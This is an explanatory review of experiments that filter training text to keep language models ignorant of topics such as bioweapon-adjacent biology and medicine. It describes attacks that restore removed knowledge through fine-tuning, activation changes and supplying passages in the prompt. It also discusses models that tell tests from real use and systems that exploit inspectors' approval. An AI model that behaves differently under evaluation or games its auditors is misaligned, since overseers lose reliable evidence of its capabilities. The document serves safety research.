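# Controlled pretraining comparisons between models trained on filtered and unfiltered text

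## What a matched pretraining comparison is

A matched pretraining comparison is an experiment that measures what a language model gains from one kind of text in its training data. Researchers train two models in the same way, except that for one of them they first remove as much as they can find of that kind of text, such as medical writing or text about AI. They then give both models the same tests. The two models are a matched pair, and the one trained on the full text is the unfiltered baseline. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on biology relevant to weapons in *Deep Ignorance*, and Rathi and Radford (2026) ran it on medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Both teams wanted a model that lacks the target knowledge (what the filter is meant to remove) but still has the retained knowledge (what the filter is meant to leave intact).

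Examining a single finished model cannot show which training text gave it a particular piece of knowledge. A model that correctly answers a question about how a virus spreads may have learned the answer from virology papers, a newspaper or a school textbook, pieced it together from general biology, or guessed, and the answer would look the same in every case. A refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge, because later training can teach a model to decline questions that it could answer. Researchers who have the training text can count how often the relevant words occur in it, and these counts correlate with what models get right. But widely mentioned facts also differ from obscure ones in other ways, and the counts alone do not show which difference matters. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) distinguish this observational work from intervention,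 in which researchers change the text, train again and measure the result.

*Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a comparison of "otherwise identical learners". In one test, the researchers trained models on English Wikipedia text after removing every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". They then checked whether the models still assigned a higher probability to "doesn't" than to "don't" in such sentences. Compared with training on the unfiltered text, accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points for a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and by 23.2 for an LSTM, an older type of network. The filtered and unfiltered models differed in little besides those sentences, so little else could explain the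 drop.

### The basic terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program then adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token would get a higher probability. The loss measures how poor the predictions were. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred contributes 4.6. Loss is useful in these experiments because it can be measured without test questions. A model that hasn't learned about a subject will usually have a higher loss on text about it. Compute is the amount of calculation training takes, and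 it grows with the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

Models are trained in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the stage that gives a model its broad base of information. It produces a "base model", which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it on worked examples and rewarding good answers. Many developers now add a stage between the two, called midtraining or annealing, which uses a smaller and more specialised selection of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between the other two. The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, gives up to 5.9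 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining, plus another 50 or 100 billion to train the model to handle long inputs. For post-training, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a figure of 45 billion tokens.

Researchers filter the early stages of training because models acquire much of their knowledge then. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that it is hard to remove afterwards. Olmo 3's midtraining is less than two percent of the size of its pretraining, but developers choose midtraining text for what it can teach, so filtering only the pretraining text could leave much of the target knowledge in the model.

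A filter is a procedure that decides, document by document, what stays in the training text. Its recall is the share of target documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it catches that are targets. Suppose a collection of a million documents includes 1,000 about virology. A filter that flags 3,000 documents, 900 of them about virology, has a recall of 90 percent and a precision of 30 percent. The model will still train on the 100 virology documents the filter missed, called residual documents, and will lose 2,100 unrelated documents. Accidental damage to the knowledge the model was meant to retain is called collateral loss. Tightening the filter usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), an experiment with text about AI, prioritized recall, even though this meant flagging 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents.

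Most of the tests are multiple-choice exams, scored by accuracy. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent, so a filtered model's score should be compared with that chance level. If the unfiltered baseline scores 45 percent and the filtered model 35, the share retained above chance is (35 − 25) / (45 − 25) = 0.5, or half. A flawed exam can let a model beat 25 percent without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on one widely used four-option biology test.

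### The effect of a removal

Let D be the full training text, S the set of documents that the filter removes, and R whatever the researchers put in its place. Write score(X) for the test score of a model trained on X, with the design of the model, the amount of training and every other setting held fixed. The quantity that a matched pair estimates is then

effect = score(D) − score(D without S, plus R)

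A positive effect means that the filtered model does worse. (Patil and colleagues subtract the other way round, so that their losses carry a minus sign.)

S is the text that the filter caught, which differs from the text the researchers meant to catch because the filter misses some target text and catches some other text. If it misses much of the target text, both models train on what it missed, so the measured effect can be small even when the target text taught the model a great deal. Part of a large effect may come from losing the other text if the filter caught a lot of it.

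If nothing replaces S, the filtered model trains on less text and may score lower for that reason alone. Most researchers therefore add replacement text, R, which also affects what the model learns. For one of their filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the text removed from midtraining with documents that contained suspicious terms but had passed a second check, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. *Alignment Pretraining* drew its replacements at random from the remaining text. Nadkarni and colleagues used unrelated documents from the next stretch of the training run. Patil and colleagues added nothing and instead cut all their collections, including the full one, to 2.4 million lines each.

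These choices can change the result. Suppose two experiments remove the same virology papers, but one replaces them with cell biology and the other with football reports. The model trained on extra cell biology might be able to answer some virology questions from what it learned there, while the model trained on football reports might also do slightly worse on general biology. Both experiments are valid, but they measure the effects of different treatments. "Removing S lowered the score by eight points" is shorthand for "replacing S with R lowered the score by eight points", so readers need to know what R is to fully understand the result.

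As a safeguard, researchers can train a third model, the control, on text with the same amount of material removed at random. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) matched each sentence they filtered out with a random sentence of the same length and similar word frequency, which they removed from the control's text. If the filtered model performs worse than the control, the loss of volume cannot explain the difference.

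Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. S can have such an effect even if it is not the only source of the knowledge and the score does not drop to zero. A single difference between two scores is not an exact measure of the effect, because they got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training exactly. They attribute this to noise from spreading the work over many chips, and therefore averaged over several runs. Patil and colleagues trained every model from five random starting points, 160 models in all, which is feasible at 67 million parameters but very expensive at several billion.

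### What the score is a score of

The formula doesn't specify what the test measures, and experiments of this design have measured at least three things that are easily confused. The first is knowledge, which is what a model can produce without help, as in a closed-book exam. The second is the ability to use knowledge supplied in the prompt, which a model can have even when it lacks the knowledge itself. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did poorly on closed-book questions but well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. This matters a good deal if such a model has a search engine, because it can look up the facts it lacks.

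Propensity is what a model tends to do, such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests, and filtering has a weaker record of changing it. Casper and colleagues, reviewing the experiments so far, conclude that filtering out whole domains of science or engineering can build durable limits into a model, whereas filtering for toxicity or for compliance with harmful requests does not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small part of the training text, which a filter can remove, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude. Their conjecture is a good reason not to read a change in behaviour as a loss of knowledge, or the reverse. *Alignment Pretraining*, for instance, asked whether text about AI affects how well a model behaves, and its answer does not establish how much the filtered models still knew about AI.

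### Models that know little about people or about themselves

Some of the interest in these experiments comes from an older proposal in AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argued for more work on AI systems that do without "human models", meaning learned representations of what people want, approve of or are likely to do. Their main argument is that human models can make audits less informative. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows about transit but little about people, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it has also learned what people approve of, the design may look good because it suits the inspectors, so its looking good is weaker evidence. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of from the material.

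The other arguments are about how a system could fail. A system with a good psychological model of people is better placed to manipulate them, or to predict which loopholes they will overlook. And if programmers make a mistake, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather they make it in a system that knows little about human values. In their toy example, the sign of the objective is reversed, which would be a nuisance in a system that solves puzzles but a catastrophe in one meant to satisfy human preferences.

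A similar argument supports keeping a model ignorant of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. A model that knew nothing about how developers test language models would presumably be less able to recognise a test.

Both proposals have drawbacks. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is unclear how to put a system to good use, or even how to tell it what one wants, if it has no model of the people it works for. Another objection is that human oversight will itself tend to teach the system about humans, which makes it harder to keep the system both overseen and ignorant. The first question, though, is whether a system can be kept ignorant of humans at all. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much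 less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Language models train on human text, so the obvious way to attempt this with them is to filter that text, and a matched pair can show how much the filtering reduced what the model learned about humans.

### Why removing a topic does not settle the matter

The evidence suggests that a model can learn things its training text does not state. When Patil and colleagues filtered out constructions, accuracy on the matching test sentences fell by an average, across all the constructions, of only 4.6 points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. The models had evidently learned most of the grammar from other kinds of sentences.

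Dai and colleagues looked for those other sentences by estimating how much each training sentence pushed a model towards the right answers. They removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction in question, about 2.5 percent of the text, and trained again. For all 15 grammatical phenomena they studied, accuracy fell further than with the random control, by a median of about 12 points. For the five phenomena common enough to allow the comparison, it also fell further than when they removed 60,000 sentences that did contain the construction. That last comparison is slightly unfair because they chose the sentences without the construction for their influence and the ones with it at random. Even so, a filter that looks for the construction would have kept all of the influential sentences they removed.

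Facts, like grammar, turn out to be hard to remove from training text. This is more surprising for facts, because a rule of agreement shows up all over a language, but one would not expect a model to infer the capital of France from sentences about other countries. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that a model had just learned and went back to the stretch of training just before it learned them. They replaced every document in that stretch that contained both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and retrained the model. Its accuracy on those facts was still 31 to 67 points above that of always guessing the most common answer, though part of this gap may be due to earlier stretches of training, which they left unchanged. The model stopped learning the facts only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which meant changing 17 to 44 percent of the documents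 instead of at most 5 percent. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a study of how facts carry over from one language to another, similarly concluded that removing the sentences in which the parts of a fact occur together did not guarantee that the fact was absent, and the researchers switched to removing its subject altogether.

Casper and colleagues list it as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has correctly let through. The problem looks even harder for knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant observed that tasks with no apparent human content leak information about the people who set them. For example, a transit network is for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle carries traces of its designer. A training text without any works of psychology would still consist of sentences that people wrote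 for other people, full of requests, excuses and prices. We can say roughly which documents are about virology, but it is much less clear which documents would have to go into S to remove knowledge of people.

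## A biothreat filtering experiment from start to finish

O'Brien and colleagues ran their biology experiment because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, are hard to keep safe. Developers usually make a model safe in post-training, by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. But anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away, often within a few hundred steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters), and the developer cannot recall the copies. The researchers, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, thought a model would be much harder to misuse if it had never learned the dangerous material.

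### The target and the filter

The researchers needed a target they could measure and write about openly without doing harm, so instead of testing for weapons instructions, they used WMDP-Bio (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public exam of 1,273 questions with four options each. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. The exam comes with two collections of scientific papers: 24,453 that contain this kind of knowledge, including the ones the question-writers worked from, and 66,360 on general biology.

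The first collection supplied the blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, went through the papers one by one and listed scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The researchers then had it judge each term on its own, to confirm that the term had to do with biological risk. They also threw out terms that are common all over biology, keeping a term only if the target papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences. That left 6,178 terms, from "filoviruses" and "phage library" to the rather less alarming "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". (The main text gives all 24,453 papers as the source of the terms. The appendix narrows this to the 15,231 that the researchers had set aside for building filters.)

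The blocklist terms come from the same body of papers as the exam questions, so the filter removes very nearly what the exam tests. This makes the experiment clean, but it also makes filtering easier than it would be for a developer worried about a danger for which nobody has compiled thousands of example papers.

A document counted as suspicious if it contained two or more of the terms. About 35 million of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents (8.42 percent) did, and the strong filter removed them all. It filtered the midtraining text in the same way, removing 9.36 percent of the documents.

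The weak filter gives suspicious documents a second check. For this, the researchers trained ModernBERT-Large, a small network that sorts texts into categories, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Trained only on scientific papers, it would have learned to recognise scientific papers, so they had a Llama model rewrite many of them as lectures, magazine-style articles and exam questions. They also added about 60,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier removes a document if any part of it scores above 0.0105, or about a one percent probability of being a target. This threshold is very cautious, and the researchers say they preferred to remove too much. In their main comparison, the weak filter applies the second check only in midtraining, where it reduces the share of documents removed to 4.96 percent. In pretraining, the weak filter is identical to the strong one. The researchers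 also trained models with other combinations of filters and a looser threshold.

On labelled test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98 percent and a precision of 44 percent. The blocklist had already flagged every web document in that test, so the test could not reveal any that it had missed. The recall figure therefore measures how well the blocklist finds scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure recall or precision on the actual training text, because labelling enough of it by hand would have been too much work. They infer that recall was high from the drop in the exam scores.

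False positives are easier to see than missed documents. The researchers randomly sampled a few documents that even the weak filter had removed, and found a news report on oil prices that mentions the Omicron variant, an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about how to make software harder to reverse-engineer. They conclude that the filters have a high false-positive rate.

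Filtering took little compute compared with training. Training one of the models took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations, while building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83 percent as many. About two thirds of the filter's operations went to having Llama write and label examples for the classifier. The researchers left out the blocklist's compute as negligible, since it only involves looking up strings, which ordinary processors can do.

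### The models

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia, an older family of research models from EleutherAI. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of English web text. Midtraining added 50 billion more, half of them new web text and the rest mainly academic papers, Wikipedia and worked examples of tasks. The researchers included more scientific text in this mixture than their recipe called for, because the unfiltered baseline had to do well on the biology exam for the scores to show what filtering removed.

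Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered datasets were smaller, so the filtered models needed slightly more than one full pass through their text to reach that total. The strongly filtered model therefore trained on repeated documents in place of the removed ones. In midtraining, the weakly filtered model instead got flagged documents that the classifier had cleared. All other settings were identical across the models.

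One training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and a $476,000 contract covered the pretraining runs for the whole project. At that price, the researchers trained one model per setting, so they did not directly measure how much the scores would vary if they repeated the same training. Nadkarni and colleagues found that scores vary between runs even when nothing has changed.

### The scores

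The researchers also filtered the exam, because some questions could be answered from the options alone. When they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, each model got at least half right, twice what guessing would achieve. They set aside the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way and called the remaining 868 the robust multiple-choice version. They also made a cloze version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

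The researchers used four standard tests to check that filtering had not reduced the models' other knowledge. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law, history and some biology. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Test | Unfiltered baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
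|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

Guessing scores about 25 percent on both versions of the biology exam. The strongly filtered model scores at that level on the cloze version, so by this measure it has none of the target knowledge. On multiple choice it scores ten points above chance and retains (35.37 − 25) / (42.97 − 25), or 58 percent, of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. That is much more than one would expect from a model described as deeply ignorant. The weakly filtered model retains 50 percent on multiple choice and 16 percent on cloze. Why the two versions disagree so much is a question about tests more than filters, but only the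 cloze result supports the claim that filtering brings knowledge down to chance.

The drops in score are too big to be luck. With 868 questions, two equally knowledgeable models might differ by four or five points because of which questions were on the exam, but the observed drops are 7.6 points on multiple choice and 11.9 on cloze. Chance could, however, produce the differences between the two filters, each of which comes out ahead on one version of the exam, by 1.4 and 2.3 points.

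MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points under the strong filter and hardly at all under the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues call the 1.7-point drop a slight regression, and say they were surprised that removing close to a tenth of the training documents did so little harm. Some of the drop may be lost target knowledge, because MMLU has a virology section. On LAMBADA, the unfiltered model scores 47.08 percent in one of the study's tables and 51.87 in another, so the test is evidently unstable for these models. The weakly filtered model's seven-point gain on it is therefore poor evidence that filtering helps.

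Almost the whole gap between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models on the cloze version came from ordinary web text. At the end of pretraining, before either model had seen the science-heavy midtraining text, the unfiltered model already scored 36.06 percent and the strongly filtered model scored 25.65 percent, according to the scores published with EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the released baseline model. Midtraining had more effect on multiple choice, where it raised the unfiltered model's score by nearly five points and the strongly filtered model's by two.

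A low score could also mean that the filter removed exam-like documents along with the biology, leaving the model unpractised at exams. To test this, the researchers gave the baseline and the weakly filtered model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which the blocklist had removed anything suspicious. Both improved by about two points, but the gap between them stayed at nearly ten, so lack of practice with the format does not explain it.

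### Training the filtered models on the removed topic

The researchers then tried to undo the effects of filtering by training the finished models further on the WMDP papers, the collection the exam questions come from. Each of the four runs went through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs adjusted all the parameters, and two trained only a small set of added ones.

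The filtered models learned from this, and their exam scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's to the end. O'Brien and colleagues count that as success. They call it resistance rather than robustness because they don't expect filtering to keep working if someone trains the model on an unlimited amount of good material.

For comparison, the researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a network's internal activity whenever a chosen topic comes up. Before any tampering, it worked at least as well as filtering on the multiple-choice exam, where EleutherAI lists a score of 29.49 percent. A small amount of further training on the papers brought the score back to the untreated model's level. The score even recovered after training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, though the same articles did not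 change the filtered models' scores.

The Wikipedia result is perhaps the best evidence in the study that filtering and suppression produce different kinds of model. The circuit-broken model cannot have learned virology from Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects, so it must already have had the knowledge, and the extra training disturbed whatever was blocking it. If the filtered models had also contained blocked knowledge, we might expect the same training to have brought some of it out.

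One attack did better against the filtered models. The researchers searched for small changes to the network's internal activity that would make it answer correctly, which requires full access to the model. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed on cloze questions. The researchers suspect it taught the models general tricks for picking out the right option.

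An attacker might also train the model on the text the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues added a test of this to the version of their study presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They compared training on the 80,000 removed midtraining documents that the classifier had scored highest with training on the same number of tokens from the WMDP papers. The papers raised the exam scores more, especially on cloze, which supports their claim that the original attack was a demanding test. They add that an attacker with everything the filter removed, not just the top 80,000 documents, could probably raise the scores as much as the papers did.

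Earlier researchers had mostly tested their safeguards against far fewer than 10,000 steps, in many cases a few dozen and at most 3,000. But O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what the model had already been trained on. An attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand.

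The researchers instead hope that good material will be scarce. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and exams, and truly dangerous text should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in for it. This is plausible, but the $200,000 includes the cost of writing exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. The papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so the attacker's task would be to select them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort of assembling such a collection relates to how well a model learns from it.

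### Putting the answer in the prompt

Supplying missing knowledge in the prompt is easier than training the model further. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. They then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt.

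The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when given it. O'Brien and colleagues note that they did not quite match it, possibly because the best performance combines a passage with background knowledge. The test is easier than real use because the models always receive exactly the right abstract, whereas a real search would also return a good deal of irrelevant or conflicting text.

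When the researchers added circuit breaking to filtering, the models failed even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking interferes with any processing of the topic, wherever the information comes from. But none of the models, including those with both defenses, withstood further training followed by an open-book test.

The safety implications depend on who is using the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can give the model a search tool could also search without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is stronger for a system that only answers questions than for one that can plan and carry out work with what it finds. They also suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could use the result by keeping sensitive biology in a separate database and connecting it only for trusted users, such as registered researchers.

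### Adding false biology

If removing true information helps, adding false information might help more. Anthropic researchers had recently changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, and O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar on a larger scale. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. The first version was meant to look plausible to a layman but have the wrong names, numbers and technical terms. For example, it described the anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped and growing in small orange colonies. The second version replaced the substance of the papers with a jumble of school-level facts about the parts of a cell. The researchers mixed these documents into the midtraining data of strongly filtered models.

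The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to relearn the topic, as measured by multiple choice. On the other measures, they brought no improvement over filtering alone, and they often raised the exam scores they were supposed to lower.

The researchers had not expected this, since wrong facts should not help a model pass an exam. They offer two explanations. The documents may have made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and style of biology, which would help them guess well without knowing the answers. Also, Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the falsehoods did not agree with one another and the models had no consistent false belief to learn. A third possibility is that some accurate information remained in the documents. Claude was told to leave common-knowledge biology unchanged in the first version and to preserve the subject of each paragraph in the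 second.

Whatever the reason, replacement text needs to be chosen carefully, because these models' scores changed with the rest of the training mixture even though the same strong filter was used for all of them. The exam scores also need to be read with caution. If the researchers' first explanation is right, a model can gain points without learning anything true about the subject.

### The limits of the study

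O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was narrow. The exam tests knowledge that is only adjacent to the dangerous kind, and it uses multiple-choice questions, whereas helping someone build a weapon might require interpreting images, using tools and carrying out long tasks. Using an existing exam as their target also spared them from deciding where legitimate biology ends and dangerous biology begins, which the developer of a real product would have to do. Their attacks show only that a model is at least this easy to corrupt, since a better attack might get more out of it.

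The researchers trained models of only one size, and these were weak for that size. They stopped training the baseline once it passed 50 percent on the full exam, with a score of 52.79 percent, and used the rest of their budget on filtered models. OLMo 2, an open model with about the same number of parameters but far more training, scored 67.32 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.43 percent. None of the models in the main comparison had any post-training, so they do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves. The researchers wanted to study next whether a larger or better-trained model would learn more from the text that remained after filtering.

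Finally, the experiment was limited to English. The web text was in English, the classifier was trained on English documents, and EleutherAI warns that the finished models work only in English. Most commercial models are trained on many languages, and a virology paper in Chinese or Portuguese would have a fair chance of passing a filter that relies on a list of English terms.

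## Deciding what to remove and building the filter

The biothreat experiment's results apply to documents that contain two or more terms from an English list, which are not quite the same as documents about biological threats. Two teams that both report removing text about medicine may also have removed different documents, so a reader needs to know how each team defined the topic and found the text.

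Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics of the medical exams they planned to use as tests. It includes symptoms, treatments, the drug industry, human physiology, virology, neurology and medical genetics. It leaves out psychiatry and psychology, public health, pregnancy and childcare, and healthcare policy. The filtered training data could therefore still include text about depression, epidemics and childbirth. That is reasonable for an experiment scored on those exams, but the experiment can't show what a model would lose if it were trained without any text about mental illness.

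Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used almost the same definition for another study of medical filtering and turned it into labelling instructions. The labelling model had to classify each document as medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology or other, based on its subject rather than its vocabulary. The classes for neighbouring subjects are for borderline documents, such as a page on kidney disease in dogs, which is full of medical words but belongs under veterinary.

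Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* raises the possibility that some abilities with both good and harmful uses are so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

### Kinds of filter

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried all the main kinds of filter to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

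The quickest kind of filter to apply is a list of terms. Chen and colleagues compiled names that call for extra caution and scored each document by how densely they occurred in it. Anyone can read a list and see what it will catch, but a list ignores context. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama judge about 75,000 web documents that their blocklist had flagged, and by their counts only about 11 percent contained what the filter was meant to catch. A list can still suit an experiment whose main aim is to miss as little as possible. *Alignment Pretraining* used one for text about AI, with rules for combining the terms, but describes the approach as probably unsuitable for training a real product.

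Filters can also make more errors on text about some groups of people than others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters for hateful or sexual content (two term lists and two classifiers) on web sentences that mention gender or place of origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged sentences they read. The researchers had picked many sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the error rate on ordinary web text may be lower. An experiment on what a model knows about people would need particular care, because a filter that removes more text about some groups than others also changes what the model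 can learn about them.

A trained classifier learns to recognise target documents from labelled examples. The simplest version in Chen and colleagues' comparison used only words and pairs of words. Another used a small language model, which takes far more compute to run but can use the surrounding text to distinguish a computer virus from a biological one. Once the examples are labelled, either classifier needs little enough compute to run on the whole training text. Researchers usually have a large model label the examples, because few have time to label thousands of documents by hand. Glarou and Jaggi drew 50,000 documents at random from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had an open-weight model label each one five times, and took the majority vote. They then trained a simple classifier on those labels.

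Researchers can also give a large model a written definition of the target and ask whether each document fits it, instead of training a filter. This needs no labelled examples, and the definition is easy to revise. Chen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but found it too expensive to run over all their pretraining text.

Loss-based scoring uses two models, one ordinary and one specialised in the target topic. If the specialised model predicts a document much better than the ordinary one does, the document probably resembles the target. Chen and colleagues made their specialised model in two ways, by training it further on harmful documents and by putting such documents in its prompt. Nobody has to specify which words or features matter, but the method takes a lot of compute because large models have to process every document.

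All these filters look for text about the topic, which is an imperfect proxy for text that teaches the topic to a model. Rathi and Radford warn that some highly influential passages may get through because they do not look medical. Chen and colleagues suggest that future filters could estimate how much each document affects the model's answers, much as Dai and colleagues did for sentences of grammar.

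Researchers often compare classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, but it also depends on how common target documents are in the test set. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of target documents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 0.94. If only one document in a hundred is a target, its F1 falls to 0.46, because it now flags about twice as many non-targets as targets. Glarou and Jaggi's classifier had an F1 of 0.78 on randomly drawn web pages, so it could easily be as good as one that scores 0.94 on a collection with a large share of targets.

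### Why the best test score did not give the best filter

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. They made the harmless ones by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the harmful ones by having a version of the same model without the usual refusals answer questions from WMDP, the exam O'Brien and colleagues also used. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score on this test, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94.

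The small classifier took little enough compute to run on all the pretraining text, so the researchers filtered with it alone, with the list of names alongside it, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They then trained models on the filtered text. The small classifier alone lowered the score on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing gives 25. Adding the list made no consistent difference. With the prompted classifier, which had done best in the earlier test, as a second step, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered baseline.

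The rise may be noise, since the researchers put the uncertainty on their main scores at 0.4 points, but the lack of any drop needs explaining. If the second step reviewed what the small classifier had flagged, as such steps usually do, Claude probably cleared many of the documents the model learned the most from.

Chen and colleagues suspect that this happened because real documents differ from synthetic ones. A synthetic harmful document answers a question about weapons from beginning to end, whereas the useful passage in a real one might be a few lines in the methods section of a vaccine paper. The test was probably too easy in other ways. All the harmful documents answered questions from one exam and all the harmless ones answered questions from another, so a classifier could do well just by telling the exams apart. Claude had also written the documents it was judging.

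The researchers also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn to recognize it from examples. Their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Scoring both classifiers on real, expert-labelled documents would help.

Anthropic had a similar problem with a classifier that screens conversations with Claude for nuclear-weapons content. Real conversations were often ambiguous in ways that synthetic data had not captured, and the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of the news.

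### Removing tokens instead of whole documents

A document filter must keep or remove each document whole, even a cookery page with one paragraph on food poisoning. Rathi and Radford found that such mixtures are common. Their document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical, and only about 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens. Removing whole documents therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical passages behind. Even short passages can matter. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents.

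To filter tokens, the researchers needed a label for each one, which they got from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They used an autoencoder built for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.

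A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four or more standard deviations above average. One feature was not enough, because a general medical feature might also respond to biochemistry, for example. Any token next to a medical one then became medical too if any of the 600 features responded to it at all, and this step repeated until nothing changed. This was meant to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

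Running Gemma over the entire training text would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text in both directions because a word's meaning may depend on what comes after it. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents. An early version with 122 million parameters scored 0.880, while ModernBERT-Large, the general-purpose network that O'Brien and colleagues had used, scored 0.812 despite being about three times the size. Training the token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well, which is useful for topics where no suitable features exist.

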